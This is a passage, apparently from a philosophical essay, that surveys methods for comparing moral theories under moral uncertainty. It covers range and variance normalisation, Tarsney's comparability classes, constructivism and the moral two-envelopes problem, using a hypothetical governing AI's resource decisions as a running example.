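| Total-welfare view | 0.48 | 41.1 | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Bounded-value view | 0.42 | 4.19 | −1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Rights view | 0.10 | 4.32 | −0.93 | 1.39 | −0.46 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | | −0.12 | **0.35** | −0.23 |

The AI chooses Mix, as it did with range normalisation. But the two rules don't always agree, and it isn't obvious why a designer should use either.

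### Equal say

Lockhart compares his principle to an election, which counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. On this view, two theories with the same credence should have the same influence over what the AI does, a requirement philosophers call equal say.

Without a statistical rule, a choice of scale that seems harmless can leave a theory with almost no influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. If designers match the two scales on a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real decision about population, because in a world of billions the totals change far more than the averages do. If they match the scales on a world with 10^100 inhabitants instead, average utilitarianism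 will determine almost all of these decisions.

Giving theories equal say could also justify rules other than range normalisation. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary because one could just as well equalise the distance from the mean score to the maximum. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection about comparing people's preferences, and mentioned a rule that amounts to equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean.

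Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some of these rules are worse than others. Suppose one theory gives four options 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The theories are mirror images, so they should have equal influence. But the distance from mean to maximum is 2.5 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so a rule that equalises this distance gives the first theory three times as much weight. Sen's alternative wrongly favours the second theory instead. Equalising either the range or the variance gives both theories the same weight.

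Range normalisation fails in other cases. In one of their cases, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value is limited, ranging from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permissible or forbidden. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Absolutism forbids the lie, and range normalisation makes lying as bad on that theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. Saving a family is negligible by comparison, so under this method Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

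Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because a theory that puts half of all options at the top and half at the bottom has a large standard deviation for its range. With 100 equally weighted options, its range is 2 standard deviations. A theory with one wonderful option, one terrible option and 98 options halfway between has a range of about 14. Normalisation gives both theories the same standard deviation, so the gap between best and worst counts for about seven times as much on the theory with rare extremes. Whether that is enough to let Sophie lie depends on how rare the extremes are.

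Two general arguments also support variance. The first treats a theory's scores as coordinates, so that the bounded-value view's 0, 7 and 10 become a point in three-dimensional space. A theory that scores all the options equally lies on the line where the three coordinates are the same, and it has no influence on the choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line. The nearest point on the line to (0, 7, 10) is (5.67, 5.67, 5.67), which is 7.26 away. With n options, the distance is always √n times the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances from the line have equal variances.

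The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. If distance is the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think straight-line distance is the most natural choice, but they accept that this argument alone doesn't establish their conclusion.

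The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we have no idea how credence is divided among the theories, and we add a little credence to one of them. The chance that this reverses the overall order of two options is proportional to the gap between the theory's scores for them. If it does, the improvement by that theory's standards equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. So if theories have equal variances, a little extra credence produces the same expected improvement whichever theory receives it.

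Here too, a different assumption supports a different rule. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, not the size of the improvement, designers should equalise the average gap between pairs of options. Variance is still the only rule that both arguments support, which is a fair reason to prefer it to range if the aim is to give theories equal say.

It's less clear that we should aim to give theories equal influence. Sepielli replied to Lockhart that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and MacAskill and colleagues accept this. If one theory implies that little is at stake in most decisions, a scale that gives it as much influence as its rivals misrepresents it.

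MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a man named Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and stops believing first that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that his own happiness does. It seems natural to say that he sees less and less at stake until he sees nothing at stake. A statistical rule cannot represent this gradual decline. Each time he gives up one value, the rule scales up the others to keep the spread constant, and when he gives up the last one, everything drops to zero.

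They conclude that statistical rules do not show how theories really compare. They recommend variance normalisation as a reasonable way to reach a decision, but only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way. A designer who uses it for every theory on the list assumes either that no better comparison exists or that the AI should ignore one if it does.

### An option nobody would choose

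So far, the formulas have used only the three options in the resource decision. Suppose someone adds a fourth, called Ruin, which would fill the new settlements with suffering. The total-welfare view gives it −900 and the other two views give it 0. It comes last or joint last on every theory, so no sensible procedure would choose it, but adding it still changes what the AI does.

| Expected choiceworthiness | Expand | Mix | Preserve | Ruin |
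|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, three options | 0.480 | **0.682** | 0.440 | |
| Range, four options | 0.480 | 0.855 | **0.872** | 0 |
| Variance, three options | −0.12 | **0.35** | −0.23 | |
| Variance, four options | −0.15 | 0.72 | **0.74** | −1.31 |

The total-welfare view's scores now span 1,000 points instead of 100. Range normalisation therefore shrinks the 60-point gap between Mix and Preserve from 0.6 to 0.06. In the choice among the original three options, the total-welfare view has a tenth of its former influence, although its credence is unchanged. Preserve wins once Ruin scores below about −526 under range normalisation, or below about −652 under variance normalisation.

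An official who wanted Preserve could get it without arguing for it, by adding a sufficiently horrible proposal to the agenda, provided that the proposal was worse on the total-welfare view than on any other view.

Sepielli objects to Lockhart's principle partly because of this dependence on the available alternatives. The problem also affects normalisations other than range and variance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post describing joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, notes that if a normalisation's results are always Pareto-optimal (no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another), it cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless one theory dictates the outcome.

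Ruin would score −900 on the total-welfare view whether or not anyone had proposed it. So if that score is relevant to how much the 60 points between Mix and Preserve should count, it was already relevant when there were only three options. This weakens one possible defense of the change, which is that Ruin's score shows the 60 points to be minor by the standards of the total-welfare view.

Variance normalisation is also sensitive to how finely designers divide the options. Suppose there are two equally good ways to carry out Preserve, differing only in which agency keeps the records, and the designers list them separately. With Ruin still on the list, the AI now has five options, and the totals become 0.61 for Mix and 0.59 for each version of Preserve. The AI switches from Preserve back to Mix because the designers listed Preserve twice. Range normalisation isn't affected, since repeating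 a score doesn't change the highest or lowest score.

MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving each option a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and using those weights to calculate the mean and variance. If Preserve has a weight of 1/4, its two versions can have 1/8 each, and the variance stays the same. This method requires somebody to supply the weights.

Choices between only two options reveal a different fault. With two options, both rules give every theory the same gap between the option it ranks higher and the option it ranks lower. The size of the original gap disappears, and the AI simply picks the option favoured by theories with more than half of the total credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this to construct a cycle:

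| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second theory | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third theory | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Theories with a combined credence of 0.7 favour policy B over policy A, theories with 0.7 favour C over B, and theories with 0.6 favour A over C. If a governing AI with these credences compared the policies two at a time, it would replace A with B, B with C, and C with A. Any statistical rule that rescales over the options at hand has this result.

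Discarding the size of the gap can also lead to a plan that is worse on every theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, presents such a case against following the most likely theory, and argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation. Suppose an AI gives two theories equal credence and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't yet know which one. After the news, it will choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, which scores 5 on the theory the news supports and 1 on the other.

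If the AI rescales over those two options, it chooses the partisan one whatever the news is, because the likelier theory ranks it higher. If the first theory is true, the news supports it with probability 0.6, so the expected score of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option scores 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. The AI can work this out before the news arrives, but its rule will still make it follow a plan that both theories rank below always choosing the safe option.

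In this example, the AI would avoid the mistake if it fixed its scale in advance, using all the options it might face. The two theories' scores have the same range and variance over that larger set, so they keep their original units. When the news comes, the partisan option gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the AI takes the safe option.

### All possible options

Philosophers call a normalisation narrow if it uses only the options at hand and broad if it uses all the options a decision-maker might ever face. A broad scale stays the same from one decision to the next, so nobody can change it by adding a horrible option, and the cycle above cannot arise. It also allows some decisions to matter more on one theory than on another. Telling a small lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same stakes in every decision.

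The drawback is that a broad rule needs a probability distribution over options, because the variance of "all possible options" is undefined until someone decides how much each one counts. Range normalisation needs only a maximum and a minimum, but many theories have neither. On the total-welfare view, for example, adding another happy person always makes the world better, so there is no maximum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore define the broad versions of both rules with probabilities. They give every theory the same expected range, or the same expected variance, over the sets of options that the decision-maker might face.

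The AI's current beliefs about which options it will face are a poor source for these probabilities, because they change whenever it learns something or makes a decision. The scale would change with them, and the AI might choose an option knowing it would regret the choice once the scale changed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. Because this prior never changes, the scale stays fixed.

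A human might have a fundamental prior as a matter of psychology, but an AI's designers would have to choose one for it, and their choice can decide the outcome. Suppose, unrealistically, that the four options in the resource decision, including Ruin, are the only ones possible. The designers give Ruin some weight and divide the rest equally among the other three. Under variance normalisation, the AI chooses Mix if Ruin's weight is below about 0.09 and Preserve if it is above. Nobody will choose Ruin, and it's hard to see what evidence could show that its weight should be 0.05 rather than 0.15.

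Specialists disagree about which version to use, and MacAskill and Ord have co-written works supporting each. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in their book of the same year, tentatively prefer the narrow one, partly because nobody can tell where a given option falls among all conceivable options. They acknowledge that the narrow version makes the choice between two options depend on a third, and say it would be reasonable to reject it for that reason.

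The article responds to the practical difficulty by saying that it aims to identify the correct decision, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. Separating these questions is legitimate in philosophy, but it doesn't help the designers of a governing AI, who need a procedure the AI can run.

### Two policies for a civilisation

Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of a cautious and an ambitious policy, mentioned earlier, shows how much can depend on these rules when outcomes are extreme. It involves three equally likely views. One sets no limits on value, one sets both an upper and a lower limit, and one sets only an upper limit.

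| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Upper and lower limit | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Upper limit only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia is the comfortable society of a hundred billion people. The 0.0001 stands for any very small positive number and the −10,000 for any very large negative one. The two policies lead to these outcomes with different probabilities:

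| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ambitious policy | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "eutopia" for any future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. The calculations below are based on their two tables and, for simplicity, treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

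The first table sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. The cautious policy is then worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.0001, or about 0.05, on the view without limits, and 0.77 on each of the other two. The ambitious policy is worth 0.70 − 0.10 × 10,000 = −999.3 on the view with only an upper limit, and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 on each of the other two.

Equalising the range from worst to best means dividing the scores on the first two views by 2 and those on the last by 10,001. Extinction still scores 0 on all three.

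| | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 | **0.53** | −333 |
| Average with equal worst-to-best ranges | 0.14 | **0.17** |

The second scale reverses the choice. On the first scale, the view with only an upper limit outweighs the others because it alone assigns a number in the thousands. On the second, its worst future counts for no more than the gap between the worst and best futures on any other view, so a 10% chance of dystopia becomes acceptable in exchange for a 70% chance of eutopia.

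The two scales lead the AI to tolerate very different risks of dystopia. Suppose the chance of eutopia is fixed at 70%, and the remaining 30% is split between extinction and dystopia. With extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the AI prefers the ambitious policy only if the chance of dystopia is below about 1 in 20,000. With equal ranges, it accepts any chance up to about 1 in 7.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also tried variance normalisation, using their own assumptions about how likely different outcomes are. This put the cautious policy slightly ahead, whereas their pairwise matching had put the ambitious policy far ahead.

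A calculation from their first table shows that the narrow result for variance depends on the prior. If all four outcomes have equal weight, the ambitious policy wins by 0.46 to 0.35, measured from extinction. If the worst future has a weight of 0.01 and the other three have 0.33 each, the cautious policy wins by 0.59 to 0.51. The policies tie when the worst future's weight is just under 0.02. Lowering that weight reduces the standard deviation of the view with only an upper limit, so each point on that view counts for more. A designer who thought the worst future extremely unlikely would therefore build an AI that took more care to avoid it.

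### News about the size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject every rule that equalises the distance between two fixed outcomes, such as the worst and best feasible futures. How good the best feasible future could be depends on how much of the universe people could ever reach. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that this region is over a billion times larger than they had thought. That discovery makes the best and worst futures about a billion times better and worse on a view that sets no limit on value, but may hardly change them on a view that does.

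Suppose an official must decide whether to help a million people, and uses range normalisation over feasible futures. On the view that puts no limit on value, helping them covers some fraction of the distance from the worst future to the best. Once the official learns that the universe is large, helping them covers less than a billionth of that fraction, so the view loses almost all of its influence over a decision that has nothing to do with distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, since learning that the universe is large is no reason to disregard theories on which size matters.

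Variance normalisation can face the same objection. If the AI calculates the variance over the futures it currently believes feasible, the news also multiplies the standard deviation on the view without limits by about a billion, and that view loses its influence in the same way.

The objection fails if the AI calculates the variance from a fundamental prior, which later news cannot change. But range normalisation can use the same prior, as it does in the broad version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe. Fixing the prior in advance protects the scale from news equally well under either rule.

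Fixing the prior creates another problem, because a prior that ignores all evidence about the universe must give some probability to very large universes. Suppose it gives equal probability to a small universe, where value on the view without limits is 1 or −1, and a large one, where it is a billion or minus a billion. The standard deviation is then about 700 million. If the universe turns out to be small, the value of anything the AI could do is tiny on this scale, and the view without limits has almost no influence. The astronomical news no longer changes the view's weight, but only because the prior had already reduced it. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that reasoning from prior ignorance could leave unbounded views with very little influence in this world.

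A theory that sets no limit on value might not have a finite variance. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it can have one if extreme values become improbable quickly enough. The variance is finite if each tenfold increase in possible value is a thousand times less probable than the last. If each is only ten times less probable, the variance is infinite, and dividing by it would give the theory no weight. The total-welfare view's influence over an ordinary decision about land or taxes could then depend on how the designers had spread probability over universes that nobody has reason to believe in.

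## Comparing theories by what they share, and the case that no comparison exists

Statistical rules use only the pattern of a theory's scores, not the reasons behind them. But rival theories often agree about part of morality. If two theories agree on how good pleasure is, designers can use pleasure as the common unit without adjusting the theories' ranges or variances.

### A shared good as the unit

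Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), describes Clara, who is certain that people ought to bring about the best outcomes and that pleasure is good. She is unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure, and 1 − p in one that values both. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon. An aestheton is the amount of beauty that, on the theory that values both, is worth one hedon. The expected value of an option O is then

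EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

Pleasure counts in full because both theories value it equally, and Clara discounts beauty by the chance that it is worthless. Suppose that chance, p, is 0.6, and a city can build either housing worth 10 hedons or a park worth 7 hedons and 8 aesthetons. The park gets 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.2, slightly more than the housing's 10.

A third theory can sometimes make two theories comparable even when they share nothing. Tarsney quotes a case from the philosopher J. L. Hudson, in which an agent has a credence of 0.6 that pleasure is the only good and 0.4 that self-realisation is. One act produces ten hedons and two units of self-realisation, and the other produces nine hedons and thirty units. Hudson thought she couldn't weigh one hedon against 28 units of self-realisation, since she is sure that one of the two goods is worthless. On Tarsney's account, she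 can if she also has some credence in a theory that values both goods, because that theory gives an exchange rate between them. A rough rate would be enough here, since the second act has the higher expected value if a unit of self-realisation is worth more than about 0.05 hedons.

But a theory with a credence of 0.001 would then set the scale for two theories that have nearly all the credence, which is odd. And if she takes two such linking theories seriously and their rates differ, she again has no scale.

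Clara's method also fails if a hedon isn't worth the same on both theories. She might accept the pleasure-only theory on the assumption that moral truths are objective, and the other on the assumption that morality depends on what people care about. Pleasure would then be good on both theories, but she would have no reason to think it was equally good on both.

Shared principles can also make theories comparable without any sum of value. In Tarsney's example, David believes in absolute prohibitions and holds that a prohibition applies whenever the probability of violating it is above 0.5. He must decide whether to kill Thomas, who is about to kill ten people but may be doing so innocently. David is 70% confident that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% confident that morality forbids killing innocent threats. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.42, so he may kill Thomas.

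Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories that share enough to allow such comparisons. He develops the general idea in his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), where he argues that the method for combining theories should come from their content, including the reasons that explain their scores.

Those reasons matter when theories weigh the same good differently. Simone divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. This theory could value the badly off more than utilitarianism does, or the better off less. If it treats deprivation as an evil in addition to the suffering, it values the badly off more. If it gives no explanation for the double weight, Tarsney suggests that r, the weight it gives the badly off relative to the weight utilitarianism gives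 them, is between 1 and 2.

Knowing that range is enough to settle many decisions. Suppose one policy gives 10 units of wellbeing to badly off people and another gives b units to the better off. The first policy scores 5 + 5r and the other scores b/2 + br/4. For every r between 1 and 2, the first policy wins if b is below 13.3 and loses if b is above 15. The exact value of r matters only when b is between those two figures.

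### Where matching runs out

Tarsney has no such method for utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing. An agent evenly divided between them might decide to kill one person only if this saves at least seven, but neither theory gives a reason for choosing seven rather than six or twelve. He concedes that comparability classes may be few and small.

His tentative advice is to average within each class and use some other procedure between classes, such as following the most probable class. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman similarly suggest that AI agents that learn from rewards should first merge all the comparable theories into one "virtual" theory, then combine it with the remaining theories by a rule that needs no common scale. Merging also reduces the effect of how finely designers divide a theory, since two versions of the total-welfare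 view would count together.

In the resource decision, the total-welfare and bounded-value views look like one class because both evaluate outcomes by people's wellbeing, but this shared basis doesn't settle how to scale them against each other. Designers could match them on the value of one extra good life in a tiny population, far below the ceiling. The total-welfare view would then have far more at stake in any decision about billions of lives. Designers could instead match the views on one extra life today, which would greatly magnify the bounded-value view. When the two views are merged using the raw scores, Expand scores 48 and Mix 31.7, but with the 0-to-1 scores Mix leads by 0.58 to 0.48. The class has a credence of 0.90 with either set of scores, so the rights view has no influence if the AI follows the most probable class.

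The scale between total and average utilitarianism likewise depends on the population at which designers match them. By Hedden's calculation in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), an AI that compares raw totals with raw averages will adopt a policy that quadruples a population of 6 billion and halves average happiness, unless its credence in the average view exceeds 99.99999999%.

As a repair, Sepielli once suggested that where two theories agree on the ratio between two steps in value, each step should count as equally large on both theories. In a world with one inhabitant, the total and average views agree that raising happiness from 4 to 10 matters three times as much as raising it from 2 to 4. But they agree on the same ratio for a world with two inhabitants. If designers equalise the steps for one person, the steps for two people are twice as large on the total view as on the average view,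 so the steps cannot be equal in both worlds. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

Tarsney's method avoids this contradiction because it requires more than matching ratios, but it still doesn't yield a common scale here. Although both views value happiness, they disagree about how much value a unit of it adds as the population grows, so happiness can't serve as a fixed unit as pleasure did for Clara.

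### Comparisons that depend on the agent

Another approach infers the common scale from which choices are rational. Hedden describes the philosopher Jacob Ross's example of someone choosing between veal and a veggie wrap who is unsure whether Peter Singer is right about animals. Saying that the choice matters a hundred times more on Singer's theory than on the traditional one means, among other things, that ordering the wrap is rational only if one's credence in Singer's theory exceeds 0.01.

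Stefan Riedener proved a theorem that supports this approach. If someone's judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty and each moral theory's ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, then those judgements match maximising expected choiceworthiness on some choice of scales. He also defends constructivism, the view that comparisons between theories don't exist independently of morally uncertain people. On this view, a comparison is correct for you if you would reach it by ideal deliberation about what to do given your uncertainty. One plausible norm for that deliberation is to keep your existing judgements unless you have reason to revise them.

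To apply this to the resource decision, a designer could consider only the total-welfare and bounded-value views and ask what credence in total welfare would make Expand and Preserve equally good choices. If the answer is 0.5, the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on both views. If it is 0.2, the gap is four times as large on the total-welfare view. With the original credences, and the rights view on the same scale as the bounded-value view, the AI chooses Mix if the answer is between about 0.33 and 0.86, and Expand if it is below that range.

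Hedden objects that this is circular as a way to find out what an uncertain person should do, because it starts from some of those answers. It could still make a person's judgements consistent, as expected utility theory does for ordinary preferences. But people have plenty of ordinary preferences before they learn the theory, whereas Hedden reports having hardly any firm intuitions about what to do under moral uncertainty. Many designers would probably be in his position. They might answer the question about Expand and Preserve with 0.3 one day and 0.4 the next, which would change the AI's choice.

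Under constructivism, two citizens could have identical credences, deliberate perfectly, and still arrive at different scales without either being mistaken. A designer who gives a governing AI one scale is therefore choosing for everyone, and can't defend the choice by saying that the scale is more accurate. The defence would have to be political, for instance that citizens had a say in the choice.

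### The case that no scale exists

In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, Gracely (1996) argues that comparing how strongly different moral systems support or oppose an act is "intrinsically invalid", and that one should follow the most defensible system. His reason is that the systems rest on fundamentally different views of ethics. Suppose the system you find most plausible mildly supports an action, while a less plausible one strongly condemns it. On Gracely's view, the strong condemnation can't outweigh the mild support.

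Hedden starts from the fact that a theory's ranking leaves its unit and zero open. He suggests that we can roughly compare two people's pain because people share a biology. If two patients undergo the same operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we can reasonably treat their suffering as similar. It isn't obvious that anything could play this role for moral theories. Comparing how much blame each theory assigns to an act wouldn't always work, because a theory on which nobody has free will could assign no blame at all and still count murder as extremely wrong.

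Some theories can't be put on a scale at all. Many people think that giving to charity is admirable but optional. On this view, if the choice is between keeping $1,000 and giving it online, either is permissible, and the same is true if the choice is between keeping it and sending it by post. But if you give, you ought to give online, because the money arrives sooner. Scores can't represent this, because keeping the money would have to score the same as each way of giving, which would make the two ways of giving equal. A governing AI would face the same problem with any theory on which a state may do more for its citizens than it must.

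Tarsney replies that the sceptics have shown at most that some comparisons are impossible. Even someone who is certain which moral theory is true may be unable to weigh a duty to her country against a duty to a sick relative, yet nobody concludes from such cases that investors should stop calculating expected returns. Likewise, the fact that some pairs can't be compared gives Clara no reason to ignore her doubts about beauty.

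He also points to comparisons that seem clear even between very different theories. Pushing an innocent person in front of a trolley seems more wrong on Kantianism than preventing $1,000 of damage to a car seems right on utilitarianism. Gracely could answer that this merely expresses how most of us feel about killing and cars. That answer is hard to rule out, but its drawback is that following the most defensible system, even if it is only slightly more plausible than its rivals, means ignoring the case. When Hedden criticises the rule of following the most likely theory, he relies on a similar comparison, between an abortion that would be slightly better than not having one and an abortion that would be monstrous. He goes on to doubt that the comparison makes sense.

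*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Carr, 2021) reports that MacAskill replies to the sceptics by comparing choiceworthiness to electric charge. The unit of charge is arbitrary, but objects really do differ in how much charge they have. Acts may have degrees of choiceworthiness in the same way, in which case the sceptics are wrong that no scale exists. Designers would still need a way to detect that scale, and they have no instrument for measuring wrongness.

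### Theories with imprecise scores

Carr calls the difficulty described so far the "easy problem" and is optimistic about solving it. Her hard problem arises when some theories have no precise scores. A theory that only ranks options has no numerical scores to average, so an agent with any credence in such a theory can't use expected choiceworthiness.

Carr doubts that a purely rank-based theory is credible. It could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse. More plausibly, a theory contains some information about the sizes of differences in value, but not exact numbers. She represents such a theory by a set of scorings compatible with it. For the bounded-value view, the set might include every scoring that puts Preserve at 10, Expand at 0 and Mix anywhere from 5 to 8.

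It is unclear how to combine two such theories. In Carr's example, theories T and S are equally probable and each has two scorings, so anyone calculating an expected score must choose which scoring of T to pair with which scoring of S.

| Pairing | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ with S₁ | 4.5 | 1 |
| T₂ with S₂ | 0 | 2 |
| T₁ with S₂ | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| T₂ with S₁ | 2 | 1.5 |

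Suppose an option is permissible if it is best on at least one pairing. Then A and B are both permissible if the model contains only the top two pairings, but B is forbidden if it contains only the bottom two. Even a perfect common scale for T and S wouldn't determine which pairings a designer should include.

Including all four pairings can discard something the designers know, even though it looks neutral. If two theories value self-realisation in exactly the same way and only the second also values happiness, the second must give a happy life a higher score than the first does, however vague the value of self-realisation is. Some of the pairings would reverse that order. Where theories do no more than rank options, Carr accepts that this kind of rule forbids little beyond options that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative. A governing AI would then have long lists of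 permissible policies and need another way to choose among them.

Her preferred solution, which extends an article she published in 2020, drops theories from the model. The agent assigns credences to hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option really is, such as "this is fine", "this is wrong but not evil" and "this is monstrous". It defines those hypotheses in relation to one another, so they lie on one scale by stipulation. The expected score of A is then

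E(A) = Σ λ × cr(the true score of A is λ)

where cr is the agent's credence and λ ranges over the possible scores. If the scores are imprecise, λ becomes a list of numbers and the agent calculates an expectation for each position in the list.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the arithmetic works once the credences are set, but asks how anyone could justify them. He imagines a man who is unsure whether to eat fish and finds two scoring functions, one endorsed by Peter Singer and one by W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties. Even if the man ignores the theories and thinks only about the functions, he has no idea how Singer's unit compares with Ross's.

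Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, who is torn between her own intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, where one unit is how much better eating it would be than doing something morally neutral. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she scores eating at −6 and avoiding at −1, in the same unit. With equal credences, eating has an expected score of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she leaves the fish. Her comparison is legitimate because she built both hypotheses herself and kept one unit in mind throughout, and this would still be true if she called them theories.

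Designers of a governing AI will usually be closer to the man with two functions. Aboodi thinks the man's difficulty is typical of people whose uncertainty comes from trusting experts or disagreeing with peers, and the designers' credences may come from surveys of philosophers or of the public. To use Carr's method, the designers would have to put the question to individuals in Inti's way, one unit at a time, and would then have a separate scale for each person.

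### Which unit to hold fixed

Suppose an animal's welfare counts either as much as a human's or 0.01 times as much, with equal probability. If human welfare is the unit, the animal's expected weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If animal welfare is the unit, the human's expected weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, so the animal's weight relative to the human's is 1/50.5, or about 0.02. If the AI could give the same benefit to one human or to each of ten animals, it would help the animals on the first calculation and the human on the second.

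This is the moral version of the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in which a naive calculation seems to show that you should swap whichever envelope you hold for the other. Brian Tomasik gives an example in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, where the choice is between helping two elephants and helping one human. Either all animals count equally or they count by brain size, which gives an elephant a quarter of a human's weight. If the unit is one human, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, an average of 5/4. If the unit is a pair of elephants, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 5/4, so each choice looks better than the other.

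The contradiction disappears once the designers write down what each calculation assumes. Call the two possibilities the equal view and the hierarchical view, and let k be the value of a unit of human welfare on the hierarchical view divided by its value on the equal view. With equal credences, the animal's weight relative to a human's is

w = (1 + 0.01k) / (1 + k)

Holding the human unit fixed means setting k to 1, which gives 0.505. Holding the animal unit fixed means setting k to 100, because a human must then be worth a hundred times as much on the hierarchical view as on the equal view. The second setting has the same effect as keeping the human unit and raising the credence in the hierarchical view from 0.5 to 0.99. A designer who picks a unit for convenience therefore makes a moral assumption at least as important as the credences.

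One proposed solution is to always use the human unit. The argument is that people know from their own experience how bad suffering is, and their doubt is about how much of the same thing occurs in other animals. If the doubt is factual in this way, k should be 1, because learning more about what chickens feel doesn't make a human headache more or less important.

But some of the doubt is moral. One person might accept the hierarchical view because she thinks chickens feel very little, and another because he thinks humans have a special dignity that makes their welfare matter more. His reason suggests a k above 1. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that fixing the human unit is safe if you think the value of a human life is much the same however you assign moral value, but that many people don't think so. Designers could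 therefore split the hierarchical view into a factual version and a moral one, and set k to 1 only for the factual one.

Another solution is to replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on the unit. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.01 is 0.1, and the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, so the two calculations agree. This amounts to setting k to 10, though, and the only argument for 10 is that it lies proportionally midway between 1 and 100. The method also fails if animals might not matter at all, since the geometric mean is then 0 however small the chance. Fixing the animal unit fails in the same case, because a human would be worth infinitely many animals.

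### If comparisons are meaningless, unknown or conventional

If Gracely is right and comparisons between some theories are meaningless, k has no correct value for those theories, so neither surveys nor an average of several guesses can estimate it. But an AI that adds up scores will use some value of k whether or not its designers chose one. The designers should stop it from adding scores across those theories. It can still average within a class, as Clara does, and combine the classes by a rule that needs no common scale.

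If comparisons between theories are real but unknown, evidence about them is useful, and designers can check how much evidence they need. In the resource decision, with the other two theories on the same scale, the AI chooses Mix when the gap between best and worst on the total-welfare view is about 0.16 to 2.05 times the gap on the others. Rough knowledge of the scale might be enough to show that the true ratio is in that range.

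When it isn't enough, designers who give the AI credences over scales and average again face the two-envelopes problem a second time, now about the scales themselves, and must again decide what to hold fixed. Suppose k is either 1 or 100, with equal odds. Calculating the weight for animals under each value of k and averaging the two gives 0.26. Averaging k first gives 50.5, and the formula then gives a weight of 0.03. Looking for a policy that does tolerably well across the plausible scales is safer than trusting either average.

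If comparisons between theories are conventional, as they would be on a constructivist view once one scale has to serve a whole society, more research won't reveal a right scale. The important questions are then who sets the scale and how. The designers should publish it, keep it the same across decisions, and settle it before anyone knows which policies it will favour, because an official who could choose its unit afterwards could often choose the outcome. Citizens would also need a way to change it without first proving it mistaken.

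Designers may not know which of these situations they are in. They can avoid the question if one option wins on every plausible scale and also under a rule that uses no scale. Otherwise, they can't build the AI without taking a side in the dispute between Gracely, MacAskill and Riedener.

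## Choosing the rule that combines the theories

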